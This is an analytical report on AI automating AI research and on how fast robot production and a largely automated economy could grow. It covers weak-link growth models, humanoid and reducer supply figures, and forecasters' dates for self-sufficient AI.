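AI systems already do much of the engineering behind new AI systems. *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, collects the public evidence. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must speed up the code that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 16.5 times that November and 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. On a test of reproducing scientific papers' results from their code, the best score rose from 21.5%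 in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

These are large gains on tasks that a computer can score quickly. The 52-fold speed-up is measured against the starting code, not code that a team has spent months improving. PostTrainBench is a tougher test, in which AI agents train small open models further to improve their scores, and the results are compared with the versions that AI companies' own researchers released. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, while the human-made versions scored 51%. More capable models have come out since then.

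The companies also publish figures about their own work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI had aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026, and it said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by its own measurements it had done so. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that month that people had still stepped in on more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

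No outsider has checked these numbers, and they measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast research advances. If writing code takes half of a project's time, AI that writes all of the code instantly can only double the project's pace.

Clark nevertheless sees an over 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He thinks AI can't yet come up with radically new ideas but may not need to, because most progress in AI comes from making systems larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. The evidence on originality is mixed. In one project he describes, mathematicians gave a Gemini model about 700 open problems. It solved 13, and the mathematicians considered one solution interesting. But Binder says the original proofs mentioned earlier concern long-standing problems.

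Errors could build up if each AI system trains the next. In Clark's illustration, a method for keeping AI systems aligned with what people want is 99.9% accurate in each generation. After 50 generations the accuracy is about 95%, and after 500 it is about 61%. Careful checks between generations would reduce the problem but also slow the development of new ones.

Among Clark's examples, the closest to chip design is AI writing kernels, the programs that make a chip carry out operations such as matrix multiplication efficiently. Meta uses language models to write kernels for its own infrastructure. Because a kernel is software, developers can test it within seconds by running it, but they can't test a new chip until a factory has made one.

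Binder's solar film is a small example of AI-assisted machine design. He developed it with Claude's help and used a newer version to estimate the size of the plants for all 36 production steps. Nobody has built the system yet. One of the catalysts in its batteries would have to last a year, but researchers have shown it working for only hundreds of hours.

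## What happens if some work still needs people

The growth rates in the last two sections assume that machines can do all the work. Suppose instead that robots can build every part of a data centre except the wiring, which still needs human electricians. Doubling the servers and walls would then add hardly any working data centres without more electricians. Economists call such a task a weak link, because it limits total output when nobody can expand it.

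The weak-link argument against rapid growth has three premises: some tasks will still need people, those tasks are essential to output, and doing more of the other tasks is a poor substitute for them. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If all three premises hold, the number of machines could keep growing without making the economy much bigger.

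### How a small human share becomes a ceiling

A standard formula combines machine work, M, with human work, H:

Y = (aMʳ + (1 − a)Hʳ)^(1/r)

Here a is the share of tasks machines can do, and r controls how easily machine work can replace human work, which is usually measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). This is different from the elasticity that defines population independence, which compares output with the number of people. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 or more, enough machines can raise output to any level, but if it is below 1, output has a ceiling.

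Suppose that only people can do 5% of tasks and that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, which means r = −1. The formula becomes

Y = 1 ÷ (0.95/M + 0.05/H)

We choose units so that M, H and Y all start at 1. As machines multiply, 0.95/M shrinks towards zero and output approaches a limit of 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 times its starting level.

This leaves out the people whose jobs machines have taken over. If workers were spread evenly across tasks at the start, machines free nineteen people for every one already doing human-only work. If all nineteen move into that work, H rises to 20 and the ceiling to 400. The last column below gives the elasticity of output with respect to population after they have moved.

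| Machine work (M) | Output if nobody moves (H = 1) | Output if everybody moves (H = 20) | Population elasticity after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 17 | 83 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 290 | 0.72 |
| No limit | 20 | 400 | 1 |

When machines have just taken over 95% of tasks, losing a tenth of the population would cut output by only about 0.03%. After ten more doublings of machine work, the same loss would cut output by more than 7%, and near the ceiling it would cut output by the full 10%. Automating 95% of tasks therefore doesn't make output permanently independent of population, though a government that measured the effect early could easily conclude that it does.

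The height of the ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. With 5% of tasks human-only, the formula gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if nobody moves | Ceiling if everybody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions, like wheels and axles) | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 or more | none | none |

### What past automation suggests

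In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to estimate these effects from American data. In their model, production requires a fixed list of tasks. Firms give each task to machines or people, whichever is cheaper, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. The studies they cite, which measure how easily firms replace labour with capital, find values of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than those estimates, because the estimates also reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines.

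Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. When something becomes abundant but can't replace the things it works with, its price falls faster than its quantity rises, so its share of income shrinks. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and by the same reasoning an infinite amount of it would raise output by 2% at most. An infinite amount of all cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by a little under a fifth.

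In these calculations, everybody stays in the same job. If the office workers moved into physical jobs and did them equally well, the gain from infinite cognitive work would be about 48% on the same assumptions, even without any extra machines.

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each industry has needed since 1950 and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

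If machines had improved just as fast but never taken over any task they weren't already doing in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth (the growth in output that extra workers and machinery don't explain) would have disappeared. A firm gains after it gives a task to a machine, because machines get better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. The switch itself brings no immediate gain, since the firm makes it when the machine and a person cost the same.

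Weak links have probably mattered a lot, but the numbers depend on ChatGPT's judgement of seventy years of industrial history. If the true rate of automation was half its estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The lost share of productivity growth also depends on the elasticity. It is 57% at an elasticity of 0.1. At 0.5, the value that Jones and Tonetti used in the January version of the paper, the loss is 134%, more than the total growth.

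### A slow explosion

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. A richer economy pays for more research, research improves the machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They run the model with two rates of improvement:

- **Machines improve as they have across private business.** Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth.
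- **All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.** Growth nears 10% a year by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

In updated figures from May, Jones has growth in the faster case reaching 13%, and he sums up that growth could explode, "but slowly".

In the slower case, it hardly matters for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of tasks for good. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything and falls towards 0.5% a year if people keep the 3%, because 0.5% is how fast people are assumed to get better at their own tasks. Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which the human share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero. Its growth eventually settles at

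growth = Φn ÷ (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ, which has to be below 1 here, measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. They estimate Φ at 0.95 and assume that the population grows by 1% a year, which gives 19% a year in the very long run. Halving population growth would halve this figure, and with a constant population growth would fade to nothing. Since the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the mid-2080s, the 19% probably shouldn't be taken seriously. It does show that an economy could automate nearly every task and still depend on human numbers for its growth.

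If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates even with a constant population. By the paper's approximate formula, this happens once machines take over more than about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year. ChatGPT's estimate is 1.7%, which is far too close to that threshold to tell whether growth would accelerate. The January version, which used a higher elasticity, implied explosive growth. The two versions' forecasts for the next few decades differ much less, with income after forty years 19% higher in the January version.

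### Two answers to different questions

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) uses a simpler method and gets a still lower estimate. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. According to MIT Sloan, he expects AI to be able to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years. He estimates that this will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over the decade, which implies an average saving of around 13% on the affected tasks. Jones and Tonetti mention a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his choices of data and got 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

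His estimate is low because he expects AI to take over little work in ten years. Weak links have little effect on it, because when costs fall slightly on a few tasks, the gain is about the same whether tasks substitute well or badly for one another. Binder objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI stays at its 2023 capabilities. That is a good reason not to use it as a forecast for the 2030s, though it may still be a fair estimate of what AI at that level could add.

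Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider AI that can flexibly replace people in most or all tasks. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, and give about even odds that widespread automation will lead to such growth by 2100. They warn against high confidence in this estimate because it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

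One of their arguments assumes that investment can produce AI workers. They estimate that the computing needed to match one human worker costs about $15,000. At that price, the economy in their model grows by more than 30% a year if it invests at least a fifth of its output, even without new technology. At $150,000 per AI worker, it would have to invest all its output to grow that fast. Their price, like Binder's, rests on a very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power, so it only weakly supports a precise growth rate.

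The case for acceleration is stronger when extra output also funds more research. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth can then accelerate even if the exponent on K in Y = AK is as low as 0.68, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

They also examine nine counterarguments, among them regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for human-made goods. They complain that many such objections identify a bottleneck but don't include an estimate of how much growth it would still allow. Under the weak-link formula, with 5% of tasks human-only and an elasticity of 0.3, output could still grow 72-fold if the freed workers moved to those tasks. Weak links could therefore allow about sixteen years of explosive growth, at 30% a year, before stopping it.

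Acemoglu's estimate hardly contradicts the odds that Erdil and Besiroglu give. He asks what AI with limited abilities will add within ten years, while they ask what AI that can replace most workers might do by the end of the century.

### Scarce nurses and plentiful steel

Binder accepts that machines might be unable to do some tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. He thinks somebody would probably have worked out how to automate that task by then.

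The 20-fold ceiling assumes an elasticity of substitution of zero, so Binder's argument does not depend on machine work replacing any human work. Twenty-fold growth takes 4.3 doublings. He expects a slow start, with electricity generation doubling in four years and again in another two, so engineers would have perhaps eight or nine years to automate the remaining tasks.

This depends on the freed workers being able to do the work that still needs people. If only a tenth of them could, H would rise to 2.9 instead of 20, and production could grow only about threefold before it ran short of people. Eight years is long enough to train an electrician, but if these jobs are as scattered as Lee expects, many of them will be far from where the freed workers live.

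Binder also distinguishes physical output from GDP, and concedes that "cost disease is real". Cost disease means that services that still need people tend to become more expensive compared with goods. As machines make an economy richer, employers in childcare or nursing have to raise wages to keep their staff, even though each carer looks after no more people than before. Something similar can happen within a single job. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

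Cost disease can make an industrial explosion hard to see in GDP figures. Statisticians weight each industry's growth by its share of spending. Suppose the output of steel, chips, robots and all other goods doubles in a year while human services grow by 1%. GDP grows by about 50% if goods make up half of spending, but by only about 6% if goods have become so cheap that they make up 5%.

A forecast of modest GDP growth is therefore compatible with an industrial explosion, if the remaining human tasks aren't needed to make machines. Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people will probably do for at least several decades: helping a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Of these, a steel mill or robot factory needs only the wiring and perhaps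 the deal. Wiring alone could still slow industry down, since every new plant needs it.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It also predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than humans at any of these five tasks that growth requires. Once no weak link needs human labour, the elasticity in Jones and Tonetti's model would no longer matter, and energy would be more likely to limit growth.

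The post's main evidence is that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks on computers. It assumes that this trend will carry over to physical work, which is doubtful while engineers still disagree about robots' hands and durability. The post is right that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023 and so couldn't show a recent change. Jones cites self-driving cars as a reason for caution, since they are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a well-known robot car race in 2005.

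### What could settle the argument

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to weak links. But the critics reject different parts of the argument. Erdil and Besiroglu's growth models and Bayesian Investor's forecast drop the premise that important tasks will keep needing people. Binder mostly denies that industry depends on the tasks people are likely to keep, and expects any exceptions to be temporary. Jones and Tonetti accept all three premises for the next few decades, but leave open whether machines will eventually do everything. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate would be low even if machine work were a good substitute for human work.

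Knowing which tasks people still do in mining, metals, machinery, construction, power and chips would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of the elasticity of substitution. Researchers could record this directly by visiting plants every year or two, instead of relying on ChatGPT. If machines began taking over 4% of the remaining tasks across these industries each year, roughly the rate Jones and Tonetti measure for computer manufacturing, their model would predict much faster growth.

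Measuring the hours of human work per tonne of steel or per robot, across the whole supply chain, would test Binder's claim more directly. If the hours kept halving every few years, the last human tasks in industry would be disappearing in time. If they levelled off, researchers could look at who was still doing the work and whether others could learn the job.

Wages would help show whether freed workers were moving into the jobs that still needed people. If electricians' pay rose much faster than other wages while office workers were losing their jobs, wiring would be a weak link that retraining wasn't fixing. Computers' share of income would be harder to interpret. It should rise if AI takes over new tasks faster than its price falls, but it could also rise for a few years because chip makers can't keep up with demand.

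## How today's robot industry could grow into a machine economy

Far more robots must be built before machines can take over mining, metals or construction, and for now people build them in ordinary factories. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast yearly output had grown since 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published the report.

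| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives a later count of industrial robots, which is slightly higher than the estimate for arms. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that rate, installations would double only about once a decade.

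Humanoid production is growing much faster, though nobody has an exact count. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists worldwide totals of 19,100 and 22,000 from two research firms, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (Yeniçağ, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted almost 25,000, or 5.3 times as many as a year earlier.

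Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments in 2026 range from just over 50,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026) to about 60,000 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Compared with 16,000 in 2025, these forecasts imply a doubling every six or seven months, so the trend has roughly held so far.

### Why the humanoid trend is a weak guide

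If output kept doubling every six months, factories would make 16 million humanoids in 2030. Market analysts expect far fewer. Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million by then, and IDC forecasts 750,000, even after raising its estimate by half.

Denain and Rivière also distrust the trend. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most current humanoids can't do much useful work, so customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. IDC attributes some of the demand to "robot schools" that the Chinese government set up to train AI systems for physical work. Since Chinese customers bought 78% of all humanoids in the first half of 2026, a change in government spending could end much of the growth.

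Smart Analytics Global gives a more encouraging figure, with over 70% of shipments going to industrial and commercial uses. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate that more than 60% were for entertainment, data collection or research. The firms may classify similar robots differently, since a robot that dances in a shopping centre is arguably both commercial and entertainment.

Denain and Rivière consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable because customers use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers have also cut prices to over 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest robots now cost about $1,600.

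Humanoids might get cheaper in the same way. Todd assumes in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, close to the 21% given earlier for the whole economy. Recent prices have fallen more slowly. By IDC's figures, the average price dropped from $37,000 to $29,600 in a year while shipments rose 5.3-fold, a fall of only about 9% for each doubling of shipments. But prices also depend on profit margins and on which models people buy, so one year of price data is weak evidence about costs.

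### If demand suddenly surged

Suppose robots become able to do most manual jobs, so that manufacturers can sell every robot they make. Denain and Rivière look at earlier surges in demand, mostly in wartime, to see how quickly production might respond. The table gives each year's output divided by the previous year's.

| Product | Before the surge | During the surge |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
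| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the most comparable cases, a surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor of output by 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière apply this to humanoids by supposing that demand surges at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 a year and output is doubling every nine months. Output doubling at that rate grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the surge would raise that factor to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, output would reach between 9 and 34 million a year, close to their range of 10 to 30 million.

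The upper end looks too high, because no product in the table grew as fast as 5.5-fold a year, even when governments ordered car makers to build weapons. But robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth more than any of these products, so companies would have an even stronger reason to expand.

### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière then estimate what manufacturers would need, starting with new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. They put construction time at six to nine months at best in China, where ten to twelve is usual, and at two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. Either way, output couldn't rise much above its existing trend until the new production lines were ready.

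To make ten million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. This estimate is based on Agility Robotics' 70,000-square-foot factory in the United States, which aims to make 10,000 robots a year but now makes at most 500. Denain and Rivière assume that it will reach 60% of its target. For comparison, the Chinese company UBTech's new plant in Liuzhou covers 14,000 square metres and has a planned capacity of 10,000 robots a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). With that much space per robot, ten million a year would take about 150 million square feet. Both figures rely on production targets that neither company has met.

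Staffing estimates vary more. Denain and Rivière expect that 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its factory, and the same ratio of staff to floor space would mean nearly 800,000 workers, though Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer people for their size. Even 800,000 workers would probably be available, but a robot industry that needed them would be far from running without people.

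The scarcest parts are precision gears. A robot's motors spin fast but with little turning force, so each main joint needs a reducer, a set of gears that trades speed for force. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40. Factories now make about three million planetary reducers a year, which suit thighs, and two million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so current output of each kind would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry got any. If humanoid production kept growing at its recent pace and reducer production didn't expand, humanoid production would reach that limit in 2028.

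| Part | Humanoids a year that world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Cameras, bearings and batteries would not be a problem.

Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. That would limit world production to about 170,000 humanoids a year. If robots don't need humanlike hands, and simple grippers are good enough for warehouses and light manufacturing, as Denain and Rivière think, production could grow much faster.

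Production of reducers should be easier to scale up than production of chips, because reducers require precision in micrometres rather than nanometres and factories can make them without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 on current plans and to grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surges.

They conclude that if demand surges at the end of 2027, factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable. Making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which would leave only about two years of rapid production.

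### How much work ten million robots could do

Ten million robots with today's abilities would do little of the world's physical work. Epoch AI reports that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, though they can work 20 hours a day. Over a seven-day week, that is 3.5 times as many hours as a full-time worker, so each robot would do the work of between a third of a person and slightly more than one. But demand would surge only if robots improved. At Binder's figure of about four workers per robot, ten million robots would replace 40 million people, out of the billions who do physical work.

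In his debate with Cotra, Lee gives the slower estimate of 10 to 20 years to go from a capable prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. He cites Waymo, whose self-driving cars now work but which still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to operate.

Lee's estimate is closer to Epoch's than it first appears. Suppose factories are making 7.5 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, output then doubles every year, and no robots wear out. The total would pass 100 million about six years after the surge in demand and a billion after nine or ten. Lee's ten years would be about right for a billion robots if everything went well, and his twenty would allow for regulation, repairs and slower factories.

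### People who work to an AI's instructions

AI could also raise physical output by directing existing workers. Forethought calls this AI-directed human labour and expects it before fully automated factories, because it requires progress only in AI's cognitive abilities. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could follow their work and advise them as they did it. AI could also improve the layout of a whole factory, or coordinate thousands of people on a building project and change the plan whenever something went wrong.

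Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains, which come to 12, and round down.

| Source of the gain | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3× | Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
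| More manual workers | 2× | A guess about how many office workers would switch |

Each gain is open to doubt. Good instructions can teach workers the best methods, but can't make them as strong or quick as the firm's best worker. The most productive firms may do well partly because they hire better workers, so multiplying the first two gains may count some improvement twice. Davidson and Hadshar make some allowance for better equipment by not using the very best firms. Former office workers would also need machines to work with.

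The textbook equation gives a rough idea of how much the shortage of machines limits output. If better and more numerous workers amount to four times as much labour, but the number of machines stays the same, output rises only 2.5-fold. With the full threefold gain from better organisation, it rises about 7.6-fold. If no office workers switch and the other two gains are at the low end of the evidence, it rises about 2.2-fold. A tenfold rise therefore looks too high for the first few years, although night shifts would help by using machines that now stand idle.

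Even doubling output would be a big change, equal to 35 years of growth at 2% a year. But this gain can happen only once, and production would still depend on the number of workers. It may matter to a machine economy mainly because it helps people build robot factories sooner. Denain and Rivière's estimates assume ordinary managers and workers, so good AI direction could shorten their schedule. Recordings of people at work might also help train robots, since data on physical tasks is otherwise expensive to collect.

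### Starting a sector that grows by itself

Suppose robots can eventually do everything. Binder asks how long a small group of fully automated factories would take to catch up with the rest of the economy. The factories reinvest everything they make, so their capital, K, grows at a rate g. They also receive a share s of the existing economy's yearly output, Y. In a year, their capital therefore increases by

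gK + sY

If they start with nothing, after t years they have

K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Let k be the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. The automated factories match the old economy when K reaches kY, and total output has then doubled. This happens after

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s)

With g = 0.7, k = 1 and s = 0.05, this is ln(15) ÷ 0.7, or about four years. The table shows how the time changes with s and g.

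| Share of existing output received (s) | Years to double if g = 0.7 | Years to double if g = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 1% | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| 0.1% | 9.4 | 16.7 |

Binder takes 13% as a rough maximum for s because that share of American output now goes into physical capital such as buildings and equipment. Halving s delays the doubling by at most one doubling time of the automated sector, which is a year when g is 0.7. A determined group of investors, or one government, could therefore start the process without persuading everybody else to save more.

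The formula assumes that the sector can buy whatever it needs. This is reasonable while the sector is small, because ordinary suppliers can provide the parts it can't make. But by the time it is as large as the rest of the economy, those suppliers would have to devote much of their output to it. As with the imported parts in the lunar factory, a gap in closure that hardly matters at the start could later stop growth.

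### Electricity takes the longest

Binder therefore also models 71 American industries separately. In this version, a planner directs investment toward the fastest-growing mix of industries, while people consume as much as they do now. Machinery and metals double within months, since the country makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity and other utilities take the longest. They are already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare capacity to redirect, and power plants need a lot of capital.

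His estimate of about four years for electricity's first doubling depends on how much the economy reinvests and how long construction takes. These results assume that plants run at wartime hours.

| Share of output reinvested | No construction delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

With 50% reinvested and a half-year delay, the next doubling takes only 2.3 years. Reinvesting more than about 70% hardly helps, because the industries that make machinery and buildings can't expand any faster.

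Tearing down offices, shops or car factories for their materials and equipment would save a few months at most. Most existing capital either produces things people need or, like housing, is of little use to industry. Davidson and Hadshar, by contrast, expect existing capital to speed up the first doublings of the robot population. Both could be right, because a converted car plant could add a lot to today's tiny robot production but can't generate electricity.

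Binder's model has more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight, assuming wartime working hours and no construction delays. He finds this broadly similar to Epoch's estimates. If production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 doubled again during 2031, the world would indeed have very roughly 10 to 20 million of them four years after the surge.

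But Binder's robots are all in the United States, while Epoch's figure covers the whole world, and Chinese companies shipped over 95% of humanoids in the first half of 2026. His model therefore requires one country that now makes very few humanoids to do as well as Epoch's more optimistic case for the whole world. The assumptions differ in other ways too:

| | Denain and Rivière | Binder |
|---|---|---|
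| Starting point | Robots can do most manual jobs and demand surges | Robots and AI can do all jobs |
| Who builds the robots | People | Robots |
| Who decides on investment | Companies responding to demand | A planner seeking the fastest growth |
| Parts | Individual components, such as reducers | Broad industries, such as machinery |
| What slows production most | Factories and reducers | Electricity |

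Binder's model treats all machinery makers as one industry, so it can't represent a shortage of reducers. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

The two estimates might also describe successive periods. Companies could start buying millions of robots once they were useful for warehouse and factory work, years before they could do every job. By the time full automation arrived, reducer makers would have had time to expand, and more of the economy would already be producing machinery. Binder agrees that this would shorten the transition, but he warns that investors might take a while to shift their money and that automated builders would be slow at first.

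### Robots in today's robot factories

UBTech's plant in Liuzhou is the best-documented recent example of a humanoid maker using its own robots in production. It opened on 12 September 2026 and can make a robot every ten minutes, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). At that speed, its planned 10,000 robots a year would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one shift a day. Running nearly all the time, it could make about 50,000 a year with enough parts and buyers. But IDC estimates that UBTech shipped only about 900 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so demand may limit production more than the line's speed does.

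The robots' jobs are fairly simple. According to Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, UBTech's wheeled Cruzr models load and unload materials, sort components and carry them between workstations. They also unpack parts and stack them on pallets alongside human workers, according to Vesti.bg's *Ерата на машините*. People, robot arms and specialised machines do most of the precision assembly. A humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws, and each finished robot is tested for over four hours.

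Another Chinese plant, in Foshan, belongs to a joint venture between Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision. The plant makes a humanoid every 30 minutes, in 24 assembly stages with 77 inspections, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China*. A photograph in People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) shows staff testing the robots in August. The plant is good evidence that manufacturers can produce humanoids in large numbers, but not that humanoids can do the factory work themselves.

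To move from carrying parts to assembling them, robots would have to cope with more variety. Chinese industry executives say that humanoids still struggle with tasks that require intuition or departing from programmed routines, according to *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). Epoch AI likewise thinks the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Most demonstrations show robots that engineers have trained for one task in one setting.

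The Liuzhou robots should also be credited only with their share of the work of making new robots. If fifty of them carried parts in a plant that made 10,000 robots a year, and carrying parts was 5% of the human work that used to go into each robot, including work at suppliers, they would account for 500 new robots a year, or ten each. Even those could not be made without people doing the other 95% of the work. Dividing the plant's whole output by fifty would exaggerate the robots' contribution, giving 200 each, far above the threshold at which a robot population can sustain itself.

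## The dates forecasters give

Forecasters who expect AI to match people within five years and those who give dates in the next century may be predicting different events, so they may not disagree. Some mean AI that can do any desk job, while others mean machines that could do every job, whether or not anybody has built enough of them. A machine economy also needs the robots, mines and factories to be in place.

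Cotra and Lee come closest to forecasting such an economy. They give dates for self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could carry on if every human died. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has asked AI researchers when machines could do all human work. Hanson has given several dates since 1998. In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at what is now Coefficient Giving, fitted a curve to the history of world output.

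| Who | When | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI exists | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not by early 2036 | Robots already in place |
| Lee | After January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI exists | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never | Robots already in place |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines could do every occupation | 50% by 2164 | Feasible, even if nobody does it |
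| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | As above |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | 50% by 2098 | As above |
| Hanson | June 1998 | World economy starts to grow very fast | About 2150 | Past trends continue |
| Hanson | September 2019 | Human-level AI | At least a century away, perhaps several | Progress stays gradual |
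| Roodman | 2020 | Fitted curve of world output reaches infinity | Median 2047 | The long-run pattern continues |

Cotra's and Lee's dates for self-sufficient AI are only a rough guide to when a machine economy might exist, because either could come first.

### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

Cotra expects companies to automate factories and software at the same time, as AI becomes much more capable in general. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI, that probably in the early 2030s AI will beat the best human experts at everything they can do remotely from a computer. She said these AIs could then direct people to build robots, and within perhaps a year or two the robots could be doing all the work of making more AIs. She is very unsure how hard this last step will be.

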